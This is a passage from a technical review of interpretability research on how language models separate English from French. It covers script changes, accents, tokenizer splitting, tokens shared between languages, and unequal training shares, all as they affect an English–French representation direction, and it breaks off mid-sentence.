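Few units survived the change of script, and the overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English was near zero, so Latin letters alone do not make the model process Hindi like English. The two romanized versions shared somewhat more units with each other, but still not many. Larger models gave the same result even though they could translate romanized text fairly well, so the low overlap is not simply due to an inability to handle such text.

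The small overlap between the versions with and without diacritics is weak evidence that removing French accents would also have a large effect. A transliteration program's diacritics are unusual in ordinary text, whereas French accents are part of normal spelling and people often leave them out when typing. Spanish, which kept more of its units, is a closer comparison because its normal spelling has accents, but the selection method makes the result hard to interpret. For example, a neuron that is equally active on all Latin-script text and inactive on everything else responds to two of the eleven languages in the original texts, English and Spanish, and has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Once all the texts are in Latin letters, it responds to all eleven and has an entropy of ln 11, or 2.40. It can therefore drop off the list of Spanish units without responding any differently to Spanish.

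Verma and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took the neurons selected for English only in the original texts and replaced their activations with averages from Hindi. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 1.50 times its normal value. The same replacement in random neurons gave a ratio of 0.96. Replacing the activations of the corresponding Hindi neurons with English averages lowered perplexity to 0.31 times its normal value, because the model often stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English. Neurons selected in both scripts had little effect, with ratios of 0.95 for English and 1.05 for Hindi. The neurons tied to a script therefore help determine which language the model writes.

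French appears in another of their interventions, which builds on the word-shuffling test. They zeroed the neurons selected both before and after shuffling. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its normal value, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) |
| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) |
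| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) |
| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neurons specific to one language are necessary for stable generation. This holds for Hindi and Chinese in both models, but for French, the neurons' effect is small in the smaller model and indistinguishable from that of random neurons in the larger one. One possible reason is that languages with a common alphabet share more neurons, so fewer are specific to French. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it shows that results for Hindi may not apply to French.

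Serbian gives a very different picture. *One Language, Two Scripts* compared 30 sentences, their paraphrases and 30 unrelated sentences in both Serbian alphabets and in English. It used five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and measured the Jaccard similarity of their active sparse-autoencoder features (the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in either). The averages in the previous section hide a large effect of model size:

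| Sentences compared | 270M | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Serbian paraphrases, same script | 0.60–0.63 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.47–0.49 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.41–0.42 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Latin-script Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
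| Unrelated Cyrillic Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The paper's claim that changing the script matters less than paraphrasing is true on average and for the models with at least 4 billion parameters, but in the smallest model changing the script matters more.

The comparisons between unrelated sentences are more informative about language, because neither meaning nor wording can explain the similarity. In the largest model, two unrelated Serbian sentences are about as similar when they are in different scripts as when they are in the same one. In both cases, they are more similar than a Serbian sentence and an unrelated English one. Writing Serbian in Latin letters barely brings it closer to English. We would expect these results for Serbian if the abstract reading were correct.

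The paper checked whether tokenization could explain the result. The two versions of a sentence had nearly the same number of tokens, and the difference in token count was almost uncorrelated with feature similarity (r = 0.055). This rules out length as an explanation, but not every effect of tokenization. The features came from the last token of each sentence. If the sentences ended in a full stop, that token would be the same in both scripts and could make the two versions look more alike. But a shared full stop would have the same effect on unrelated sentences, so it can't explain why two versions of the same sentence score so much higher than unrelated sentences.

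*The Latin Substrate* tested whether a vector can change the script a model writes in. It used two Llama-3.1 models, two Aya Expanse models and 900 FLORES sentence pairs, with Hindi and Arabic written in both their native scripts and Latin letters. At each layer, the script-switching vector was the average internal vector for one version minus the average for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding these vectors usually switched the script and largely preserved the meaning.

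Switching from Latin letters to a native script worked almost every time at strengths where the opposite switch was less reliable. The study found a similar asymmetry in attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Copying the activations of five late-layer heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on romanized Hindi made the model switch to the native script on all the test prompts. Copying in the other direction switched the script on 77% of them. The paper concludes that a few heads control non-Latin output, while Latin output depends on many weak contributions throughout the model.

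The paper averaged the Hindi and Arabic versions of the vector and tested the result on scripts it was not built from. Steering toward Latin script worked for most languages in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and several other scripts. Steering away from Latin worked less consistently, and the output went to different scripts. Polish sometimes drifted toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai and French toward Arabic. The French result may partly reflect the Arabic sentences used to build the vector, but its sources included no Cyrillic or Thai text. The paper interprets the vector as a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin scripts. On that interpretation, the vector cannot separate English from French, because both use Latin script.

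### Why the script results differ

Verma and colleagues conclude that models organize languages mainly by surface form, while *One Language, Two Scripts* concludes that features capture meaning beyond the script. Both can be right, because they count different things. Verma and colleagues selected units that respond to few languages, which excludes most features that represent content, while the Serbian study counted every active feature. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script. Of these, 80 represent its content and are the same in both scripts, and 20 respond to the language in that script and are completely different. The similarity is then 80/120, or 0.67, for all active features, but 0 for the language-associated ones.

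The texts also differ. Both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use, so a model has probably seen many of the same words in each. Verma and colleagues mostly used a program's transliterations, which may not match the way people type Hindi or Russian in Latin letters. A model could therefore process such text differently because it is unusual rather than because it is in Latin script. *The Latin Substrate* partly avoids this problem by using common romanized forms of Hindi and Arabic, and finds that a shared direction can be used to switch between scripts.

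Depth in the model may also matter. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for the original and romanized texts peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, in the middle of the model. This makes sense because the scripts have different tokens at the input and need different tokens at the output. The linear probes in *The Latin Substrate* are almost perfect in later layers but start near chance in Llama-3.1-8B, which is surprising because the input tokens already differ. In the Aya models, probes did well in most layers, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Its other two measures, the similarity of the average vectors and their separation relative to the spread within each script, are better evidence that scripts become easier to tell apart in later layers.

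A probe can distinguish two scripts with near-perfect accuracy even when their features largely overlap, because it needs only one consistent difference between them.

### What applies to French accents

The Serbian result makes it more plausible that a model can represent a language separately from its written form. But that result comes from vectors inside the model, which represent whole passages of text. The English–French direction comes from unembedding vectors, each of which belongs to one exact spelling. If "Avril" and "avril" are both tokens, they have separate vectors, and the model must be able to choose between them. Spelling conventions could therefore affect the English–French direction even if the middle layers largely ignored them.

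Tests of models on text with altered accents provide some indirect evidence. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, measured the relative drop in accuracy when researchers altered a question's text. Incorrect accents in Italian caused an average drop of 0.10, which would reduce an accuracy of 70% to 63%. Adding optional diacritics to Farsi caused a drop of 0.41, and romanizing Chinese a drop of 0.60. Italian is the best guide to French here because it uses the Latin script and its normal spelling includes accents.

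*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports French results for Gemma-3-12B. When accents were changed, the model's accuracy ranged from 91.25% to 92.50% on a reading comprehension test and from 74.38% to 77.50% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests about 160 questions per test, so the larger spread would be five answers. Keyboard errors produced a wider range on the second test, from 70.63% to 76.88%.

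These results suggest that accents matter little for understanding French, but they don't show whether accents affect the English–French direction. As romanized text shows, a model can understand two versions of a sentence and still use different language-associated units for them. An accuracy test would also miss a change in preference between French and English words if the model still chose the right answer.

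Accents are useful for identifying French. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 71,757 French words from 78,169 German ones, and removed accents and capitals first because accents would have provided a "near-trivial" shortcut. This is evidence about spelling, not about what a language model uses. In English–French lists, some pairs, such as "representation" and "représentation", differ only by an accent, and averaging many such pairs cannot separate a step toward French from a step toward accents.

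### Recomputing the direction

To test whether accents and capitals affect the English–French direction, researchers could average the difference vectors again using only some of the 46 pairs. They would keep pairs such as "house" and "maison", in which the French word has no accent and both words start with a lowercase letter. This test is simpler than the regression described in the previous section and does not assume that the effects of accents and capitals are additive. Neither Park and colleagues nor Marinov and colleagues report it.

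A shorter list gives a noisier average, so the new direction would differ somewhat from the old one even if spelling had no effect. If 26 pairs remained, the noise in the average would rise from about 15% of the typical length for a single pair to about 20%. Drawing many random sets of 26 pairs from the original list and computing a direction from each would show how much difference to expect from the shorter list alone. If the direction from the unaccented, lower-case pairs differed from the original more than nearly all of the random ones did, accents, capitals or something that accompanies them probably affected it. Unaccented French words may also be shorter or more common than accented ones, so a difference alone would not prove that accents were responsible.

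The same test could help explain the overlap with capitalization. If the overlap disappeared when the list had no pairs that differ in capitalization, pairs like "April"/"avril" probably caused it. If it remained, the more likely cause would be a correlation in the vocabulary or another property of the list.

Capitals allow an even closer comparison, because most words have a form with a capital and one without. Where all four forms are single tokens, researchers could compare the lower-case language step with the capitalized one:

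γ(maison) − γ(house) and γ(Maison) − γ(House)

If changing the language has the same effect whether or not a word has a capital, the two differences should be nearly equal. Researchers could also pair "April" with "Avril", the form used at the start of a French sentence, instead of "avril", so that both words have a capital.

Standard French rarely has two forms that differ in accents but not in meaning, because a word usually has only one accent pattern. Removing the accent, as in "annee", may not work either, because the tokenizer may split the unaccented form into pieces. Pairs of standard words that differ only by an accent, such as "ou" (or) and "où" (where), or "sur" (on) and "sûr" (sure), also differ in meaning.

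Whole sentences avoid this limitation. Researchers could remove the accents from the 231 French passages that Park and colleagues used to test the direction, then measure how far the average score moves toward the average for the 209 English passages. If it moved 5% of the way, accents would matter little to the score, while a 50% move would mean they account for much of what the direction detects in French text. Removing accents also changes how the tokenizer splits words, so researchers would need to compare passages whose token count stayed the same.

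## Token length and shared word pieces

Tokenizers also split correctly accented French more often than English, because of how engineers build the vocabulary. LLaMA-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, as *EuroLLM* (2024) notes. This procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it is full. As a result, common words become single tokens while rare words stay in pieces.

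Which words count as common depends on the sample. If it is 95% English and 5% French, a French word must be 19 times as frequent in the French text as an English word is in the English text to reach the same count. French adjectives and verbs also have more forms than English ones, so the count for "small" is split in French among "petit", "petite", "petits" and "petites".

### Tokens per word in English and French

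*CroissantLLM* (2024), which describes a bilingual French–English model, shows how much the sample used to build a tokenizer matters when the vocabulary is about the size of LLaMA-2's. The model's developers used a sample with a large share of French. The Llama tokenizer of the time was about 17% less efficient than theirs on French web text and up to 40% less efficient on encyclopedia text. With Llama's tokenizer, the 303 billion French tokens in their training data would have become more than 360 billion. Their tokenizer was also slightly more efficient in English, because its vocabulary did not have to cover languages besides French and English.

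Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies but still split French more. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, measured tokens per word in news text:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | French | Extra tokens per French word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 131,072 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 13% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 255,029 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 16% |
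| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 1.23 | 1.61 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 151,665 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 1.23 | 1.67 | 36% |

Mistral's and Llama's vocabularies are almost the same size, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Mistral probably used a sample with more French.

The Mistral figures still apply to some current models. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) says Mistral Small uses a tokenizer called Tekken, and Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, report that three of the nine recent models they tested use it too. Across their models, English took about 1.4 tokens per word. French was in a group of languages that took 1.4 to 1.9, while Finnish, Maltese, Greek and several others took 2.6 to 3.1. Their English figure is higher than that of Nayeem and colleagues, who used different texts, so it is safer to compare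 languages within one study than across the two. In both studies, French is among the languages that tokenizers split least after English.

### Which French words stay on the list

The pieces of a split word cannot easily stand in for the unembedding vector it lacks. To write "princess", LLaMA-2 predicts "prin", adds it to the text, computes a new context vector, and then predicts "cess". Let x be the text so far and x′ the same text with "prin" added. The log-odds of "princess" against the single token "queen" are

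log [P(princess) / P(queen)] = λ(x) · (γ(prin) − γ(queen)) + λ(x′) · γ(cess) − log Z(x′)

Z(x′) is the denominator of the softmax after "prin". Unlike the formula for two single tokens, this one contains two context vectors, and Z(x′) does not cancel. Park and colleagues therefore kept only single tokens, and Marinov and colleagues did the same for their three models.

The rule removes far more French words than English ones. Schut, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, counted the tokens in a set of translated words. The table shows how many were single tokens in each model:

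| Model | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 65 of 75 (87%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 of 75 (73%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Aya-23-35B | 59 of 75 (79%) | 32 of 64 (50%) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 66 of 75 (88%) | 39 of 64 (61%) |

Mixtral is the best proxy for LLaMA-2 because their vocabularies are about the same size. The French percentages are probably too low for everyday vocabulary, since Schut and colleagues chose words partly to vary the number of tokens and included "thermodynamique" and "incompréhensibilité". Nayeem and colleagues also found that, in 1,000 pairs of very common words, tokenizers keep the great majority of the English words whole. A pair stays on the list only if both words are single tokens, so whether it stays usually depends on the French word.

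The remaining French words are mainly short and common, like "ami", "avril" and "maison". Both words in each remaining pair are one token long, so token length adds nothing to the English–French direction when the differences between pairs are averaged.

Using only single-token words limits which words the direction is based on. The step from English to French could be different for long or technical words than for "house" and "maison", and Park and colleagues' tests would not detect this because they also use only single-token words.

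The rule also favors words with the same spelling in both languages. About 16 of Schut and colleagues' 75 English words, including "table", "menu" and "taxi", are also French words. Such a word is a single token in French whenever it is one in English, and its use in English text makes it more likely to become one. Only 10 of the 75 English words are split in Mixtral, so at least 6 of the 16 are single tokens, and probably most are. A filtered list is therefore likely to contain a larger share of these words than the dictionary it came from.

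### Token length in whole sentences

French sentences contain the words that the list leaves out. Llama-3.1's tokenizer averages 1.67 tokens per French word, so 40% of French tokens come after the first token of a word, compared with 19% for English. With Mistral Small's tokenizer, the figures are 30% for French and 21% for English. Some of these tokens may be punctuation, but at many of these positions the model is finishing a word, often with few plausible endings.

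When researchers average over all the tokens in French and English sentences, the French average includes more positions in the middle of a word, so the difference between the averages partly reflects position within a word. Researchers could reduce this effect by using only positions where a new word is about to start, or by comparing sentences with the same number of tokens per word.

Split words may also make steering less effective. Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 from male to female after the prompt "The prince matured and eventually became the". The most likely next token was "king" at first and "queen" at the higher strengths, but at a strength of 0.2 it was "em". They explain that "em" begins royal words such as "emperor". Because it could also begin "empress", steering toward female need not make it less likely.

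The first piece of a French word can be just as ambiguous, because it may also begin English words. Steering toward French may then raise that piece's probability less than it raises the probability of "maison". This could be one reason Marinov and colleagues found only limited control over generated text.

### Tokens that serve both languages

Even when a French word is a single token, its vector may also represent pieces of English words, because each token has one vector for all its uses. Park and colleagues point out that "bas" (down) and "est" (east) have this problem. LLaMA-2 uses "bas" in "basalt", "basil" and "basin", and "est" in "estuary", "estrange" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues write that they cannot handle this problem and that it adds "a lot of noise" to their results.

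The same thing happens with whole words. "Pain" is French for bread, "coin" for corner and "chat" for cat. Schut and colleagues' word list contains "chat", along with "main" for hand and "but" for goal. When a model's training data is mostly English, nearly every "but" in it is the English conjunction. The pair "goal" and "but" therefore mostly measures the difference between an English noun and an English conjunction.

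A simple model shows what this does to a difference vector. Suppose a share p of a token's uses are English. Let f be the vector the token would have if it appeared only in French, and g the vector it would have if it appeared only in English. Assume that its actual vector is the weighted mix (1 − p) f + p g. If the English word in the pair has the vector e, the difference vector is

d = (1 − p)(f − e) + p (g − e)

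The first term is the step from the English word to its French translation, shrunk by the factor 1 − p. The second is a step between two English uses, such as from "bread" to "pain" in the sense of suffering, and has nothing to do with French. If f − e is purely a language step of length 1, and g − e is perpendicular to it and also has length 1, the numbers are:

| English share of uses, p | Language part | Unrelated part | Cosine with the language step |
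|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Treating the vector for "pain" as an average of f and g is a simplification. Training adjusts the vector until the token gets suitable scores both after English text about an injury and after French text about a bakery, and the result need not lie on the line between f and g. The simplification still shows why a French word with many English uses can be a poor example of the language step.

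Shared word pieces affect the average much less than the individual pairs. Suppose 10 of the 46 French tokens have p = 0.5 and the others have only French uses. The language part of the average falls from 1 to 41/46, or 0.89, but normalization restores the length. If the ten tokens' non-French parts point in unrelated directions, together they add a vector of length only about 0.5 × √10 / 46, or 0.03, to the average and turn its direction by about 2 degrees. In this case the effect is noise, and it changes the leave-one-out histogram more than the direction.

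However, the unrelated parts may have something in common. If many of the French tokens also begin longer English words, their vectors could share whatever distinguishes word beginnings from whole words. If all ten unrelated parts pointed the same way, they would turn the direction by about 7 degrees, and a longer list compiled by the same method would not reduce the angle.

### Words with identical spelling

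English tokens can also have French uses. If a share q of the English token's uses are French, and the language step is the same for those uses, the language part of the difference vector shrinks to 1 − p − q. The word "table" is the same token in English and French, so q equals 1 − p and the language part is zero. The whole difference vector is also exactly zero, with or without the simplification, because it is a vector minus itself.

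Such a pair does not change the English–French direction, because it adds zero to the sum and normalization removes the effect of dividing by a larger number of pairs. In the leave-one-out test, however, it scores zero, the average for random pairs, which makes the direction look less consistent than it is. This could matter more for closely related languages. Dutch and Swedish, for example, share "hand" and "arm". If the Dutch–Swedish list contained such words, that would help explain the weaker result that Marinov and colleagues report for those languages.

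Words spelled the same in both languages also conflict with Park and colleagues' definitions. "Table" alone does not show whether the model is writing English or French, and the difference between two identical words is zero, which is not a positive multiple of any direction.

### Training models with separate tokens

Researchers can remove this overlap by training a model in which the two languages have separate tokens. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual models, each with 85 million parameters, not counting token vectors. Each model paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili; none included French. The tokenizer split the text the same way every time. The researchers varied only whether a piece that appeared in both languages had one token number, and therefore one vector, or a separate number and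 vector for each language.

For each language pair, they trained one model that shared all identical tokens, one that shared those with the most similar meanings in the two languages, one that shared those with the least similar meanings, and one that shared none. They then trained the models further on two tasks using only English examples, and tested them in both languages. The Spanish results are the closest to what we might expect for French:

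| Tokens shared by English and Spanish | Inference accuracy, English | Inference accuracy, Spanish | Question-answering score (F1), Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.8% | 74.6% | 52.8 |
| Most similar meanings | 78.5% | 74.0% | 48.6 |
| Least similar meanings | 79.2% | 74.6% | 51.6 |
| None | 76.7% | 42.7% | 7.5 |

The inference task has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Without shared tokens, the model transferred little of what it had learned in English to Spanish. Shared tokens with less similar meanings in the two languages helped about as much as those with more similar meanings, but they were also much more frequent, making up 67% of the Spanish text compared with 19%.

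Kallini and colleagues also compared each token's average internal vector in English text with its average in the other language. For the four languages more distant from English, in the model that shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, those tokens had more similar vectors than unshared tokens with similar meanings. For Spanish and German, the two groups did not differ significantly. Sharing a token can thus pull unrelated uses together, as assumed in the weighted mix, although these vectors come from a middle layer and are not unembedding vectors.

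Few bilingual models use separate tokens for each language. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), a study of Dutch and English, notes that many related studies share every identical form between the languages. Researchers could test the English–Spanish direction directly with Kallini and colleagues' models by computing it from the same word list with and without shared tokens. However, the comparison would not isolate the mixing of uses, because the models without shared tokens also connect the two languages less well.

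For an existing model such as LLaMA-2, researchers could estimate p for each French token by counting its uses in a sample with the same proportions of English and French as the training data. They could then drop the pairs with a high p and recompute the direction, or keep all the pairs and include p in the regression described earlier. In the simple model, the difference vector changes linearly with p, so the constant in the regression estimates the step to a word that appears only in French.

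## Unequal amounts of English and French training text

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on LLaMA-2, reports that 89.70% of the model's training documents are in English and 0.16% are in French, or about 560 English documents for every French one. German, at 0.17%, is the only language besides English with a larger share than French. Another 8.38% of the documents are in no identified language, partly because they contain program code.

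These are shares of documents, not tokens, and a language identification program determined each document's language. A small share can still be a lot of text. LLaMA-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so if French documents were about as long as the others, roughly 3.2 billion of those tokens were French.

Developers of newer models tend to disclose less. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) counts Llama 2 among the few models with a published language distribution. For other open models, it estimates the distribution from text each model generates at random, and finds a strong bias toward English. It checks the method against Llama 2's published figures using a rank correlation, which tests only whether the languages are in the right order and so doesn't confirm the estimated ratio of English to French.

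*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that 8% of Llama 3's training data is multilingual but gives no figure for French, and it describes the language distribution of Mistral's training data as unknown. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual open model trained partly on FineWeb-2, a web collection. French makes up 7.28% of the documents in FineWeb-2, behind Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese. But the developers kept only 10% or 33% of the documents in each of these languages, so 7.28% is not the share of French in the final training data.

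### Why a better word list does not help

How often a token appears in the training data depends on how much text there is in its language and on how common the word is within that text. For "maison" and "house", the log of the ratio of their counts is

log [count(maison) / count(house)] = log (N_F / N_E) + log [r(maison) / r(house)]

N_F and N_E are the amounts of French and English text, r(maison) is the rate of "maison" in French text, and r(house) is the rate of "house" in English text. The first term is the same for every pair, about −6.3 in LLaMA-2, while the second varies from pair to pair.

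A French word could make up for this imbalance only if it were 560 times as common in French as its translation is in English, and the ratio for everyday translations is far lower. The French word is therefore the rarer token in almost every pair. The exceptions are French words such as "but" ("goal"), whose tokens occur mostly in English text.

Accents and capitals are easier to deal with than frequency because a list can include pairs that agree in both. Choosing English words that are as rare in the training data as the French ones would require a second term of +6.3, so the list would compare common French words with extremely rare English ones. No list can make both terms zero, because equalizing the total counts makes the words unequal within their languages, and vice versa.

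Regression on the total counts is possible in principle, because the second term gives them some variation. It requires assuming that a word's vector changes in the same way whether the word is rare within its language or its language is rare in the data. It also requires extrapolating a long way. Suppose the second term has a standard deviation of 1 over the 46 pairs. The noise in the estimated step between words of equal frequency is then

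√(1/46) × √(1 + 6.3²) ≈ 0.94

times the noise of a single pair, compared with 0.15 for the plain average. The correction would use up nearly everything gained by averaging 46 pairs.

### How the imbalance enters the vector

Some models give each token its own bias, a fixed number added to the token's score. These biases could store how common each token is. LLaMA-2's output layer has no bias, so this information has to come from the dot product of the context vector with the token's unembedding vector.

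The log-odds identity shows what follows. Take the difference vector dᵢ of pair i, with French word fᵢ and English word eᵢ, and average the identity over all contexts in the training data. The difference vector doesn't depend on the context, so only the context vector needs averaging:

μ · dᵢ = average over contexts of log [P(fᵢ | x) / P(eᵢ | x)]

Here μ is the mean context vector. Averaging over the pairs as well gives

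μ · γ̃ = average log-odds of the French word over the English one

This equation is exact for any model without an output bias. When most of the training text is English, the right side should be well below zero, so γ̃ cannot be perpendicular to μ. In this sense, part of the direction must reflect the base rate (how much less often French words occur overall).

With a ratio of 500 to 1, the log of the base rate is −log 500, or about −6.2. This number isn't very sensitive to errors in the published shares. If the data actually contained twice as much French, the log would change by only 0.7.

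A bigger problem is that the average of the log-odds is not the log of the ratio of the counts. Suppose "house" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in English contexts and "maison" 1 in 100 million, and the two are reversed in French contexts. The log-odds are then −9.2 in English and +9.2 in French. With 500 English contexts for every French one, the average is about −9.2, but the log of the ratio of the counts is −6.2. The model's confidence about the language of the text affects the average as much as the base rate does.

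Borrowed words add to the uncertainty. There is 560 times as much English as French text, so if "maison" were even 1/560 as common in English as in French, half of its occurrences would be in English documents, and its total count would be twice its count in the French text.

The example with "house" and "maison" also shows why the identity alone does not prove that γ̃ contains a separate frequency component. A vector that represented only language would also have a negative dot product with μ, because μ is mostly an average of English contexts.

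It is easier to see what the base rate requires in a context that gives no clue to the language, such as the start of a document. If the text so far affects the choice between the two words only by indicating the language, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(maison | x) / P(house | x)] = log [P(x | French) / P(x | English)] + log (N_F / N_E) + log [r(maison) / r(house)]

The first term on the right measures the evidence in the text, and it is zero when the text fits both languages equally well. If the two words are also equally common within their languages, only the middle term remains, and the log-odds should be −6.2 when there is 500 times as much English training text as French. The text then has to favor French by more than 500 to 1 before "maison" becomes more likely than the English word.

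A model without a bias can produce this −6.2 in two ways. In the first, all context vectors share a component, and the vectors of French tokens are shifted so that this component lowers their scores. The English–French direction would then contain a frequency component in addition to language. In the second, context vectors start at −6.2 along the language axis and move up as evidence of French accumulates. The context vectors would then encode the base rate, and the direction could represent language alone. Both ways give identical predictions, so we can't tell from the predictions which one the model uses.

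### Frequent and infrequent synonyms

One way to look for a frequency component is to compare the English–French direction with a direction for frequency. Park and colleagues built a frequency direction from 32 pairs of English synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Under the ordinary dot product, this direction overlaps strongly with many concepts that should be separable from it. Under the causal inner product, the overlaps are much smaller, which they present as an improvement. Their heatmaps include the frequency direction's overlap with English–French, but they do not discuss it separately.

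The average γ̃ is the same vector under both inner products. Only the angles change, so a smaller overlap with the frequency axis does not mean that the vector contains less frequency. Suppose that tokens vary ten times as widely along a frequency axis as along a language axis, and that γ̃ consists of one unit of language and two units of rarity. Its ordinary cosine with the frequency axis is 0.89, while its causal cosine is only 0.20, because two units are small compared with the variation in frequency across the vocabulary. The two units of rarity are still in the vector and contribute to its dot product with every context vector.

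The English and French shares of the training data could have an effect even if the overlap were exactly zero. "Terrible" is less common than "bad" within English text, while "maison" is common in French text and rare in LLaMA-2's training data only because French text is rare. The model should usually score "terrible" somewhat lower than "bad" in English, but it should stop favoring "house" over "maison" once the text is clearly French. It could therefore represent these two kinds of rarity along different directions, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has ample room for both.

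French tokens have also had less training. "Terrible" is rarer than "bad", but both have appeared as the correct next token many times. If the vectors of less-trained tokens have something in common, it would be part of the English–French direction but nearly absent from the synonym direction. The synonyms have a different confound, because "terrible" is stronger than "bad".

Noise makes small overlaps even harder to interpret. If noise makes up half of the squared length of each estimated direction, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, a true overlap of 0.4 will appear as 0.2.

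Researchers could measure the base rate more directly, without synonyms. The vector Cov(γ) μ has a causal inner product with γ̃ equal to μ · γ̃, the average log-odds from the identity. The causal cosine between the two is therefore

μ · γ̃ / (s ‖γ̃‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the tokens' average scores over the vocabulary and ‖γ̃‖ is the causal length of γ̃. If s were 2, the length 20 and the average log-odds −6.2, the cosine would be −0.16, or about 2% of the direction's squared length. These values of s and the length are invented, but they show that a base rate of 500 to 1 doesn't have to dominate the direction. Some of this overlap could also be due to language, because μ comes mostly from English contexts.

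### Two copies of English

To isolate the effect of training shares, researchers need two languages that differ in nothing else. No two natural languages meet this condition, but English and a copy of it do. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues gave every token in a model's vocabulary a copy with a different number, and assigned each training text at random to the original tokens or to the copies. The two "languages" have the same grammar, meanings, spelling and word frequencies, and a sentence has the same number of tokens in each. K and colleagues, and Dufter and Schütze, had used such copies in 2020 to study BERT, an earlier language model, and called the second language "fake".

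Schäfer and colleagues trained small models, with 85 million parameters apart from the token vectors, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books divided between two copies of English. When each copy supplied half the text, the model treated them almost as unrelated languages. Its perplexity was 26.1 on each copy, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on half as much text in a single copy. With a 90–10 split, the rarer copy benefited from the common one, and its perplexity was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth of the text alone.

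The split also changed the token vectors. At 50/50, the vectors of twin tokens had an average cosine of 0.02, hardly more than random pairs. With an unequal split, the average rose to 0.28, with a larger increase for frequent tokens. (The main text gives the 0.28 figure for a 90/10 split, but the appendix gives it for 95/5.) If all the vectors had length 1, this change would shorten the difference vector between twins from 1.4 to 1.2.

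This is good evidence that training shares alone can change how the vectors of two languages relate. It doesn't show that the shares add a common frequency step to the difference vectors, because Schäfer and colleagues did not average the differences between twins. The vectors they measured were those for input tokens. In some models, such as Gemma, these are also the unembedding vectors, but in others the two sets are separate.

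They repeated the experiment with English and French books, once with separate tokens for each language and once with shared tokens for identical pieces. They compared the models' internal vectors for 500 parallel passages. The table gives the average cosine between matching tokens at four of the twelve layers.

| Languages | Split | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
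| Two copies of English | 50/50 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.66 | −0.21 |
| Two copies of English | 90/10 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 50/50 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 90/10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| English and French, shared tokens | 50/50 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| English and French, shared tokens | 90/10 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

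The unequal split brought the vectors for the copies of English closer together at every layer, but made little difference for English and French. French also gained less from English than the rarer copy of English did. With separate tokens, perplexity on French was 31.9 at the 90/10 split, compared with 34.1 for a model trained on the French tenth alone.

The French result is limited evidence that the split matters less for real languages. A ratio of 9 to 1 is 2.2 in natural log units, about a third of the 6.3 for LLaMA-2. Two languages can also stay equally similar overall while the step between them changes direction. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small may rely on surface features, which the copies share but English and French do not.

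Another of their experiments shows that the base rate depends on the order of the training data as well as the overall shares. They trained a model on only the first copy of English, then for equally long on only the second. Each copy supplied half of the training text, but by the end the model assigned almost no probability to tokens from the first copy, and its perplexity on that copy was above one billion. Published shares such as LLaMA-2's do not include the order of the training data.

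### Models with different shares of French

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the shares of five real languages. They trained models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data and the other four dividing the rest equally. All the models use a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, so the mix does not affect how words are split. These mixes give the following ratios of English to French:

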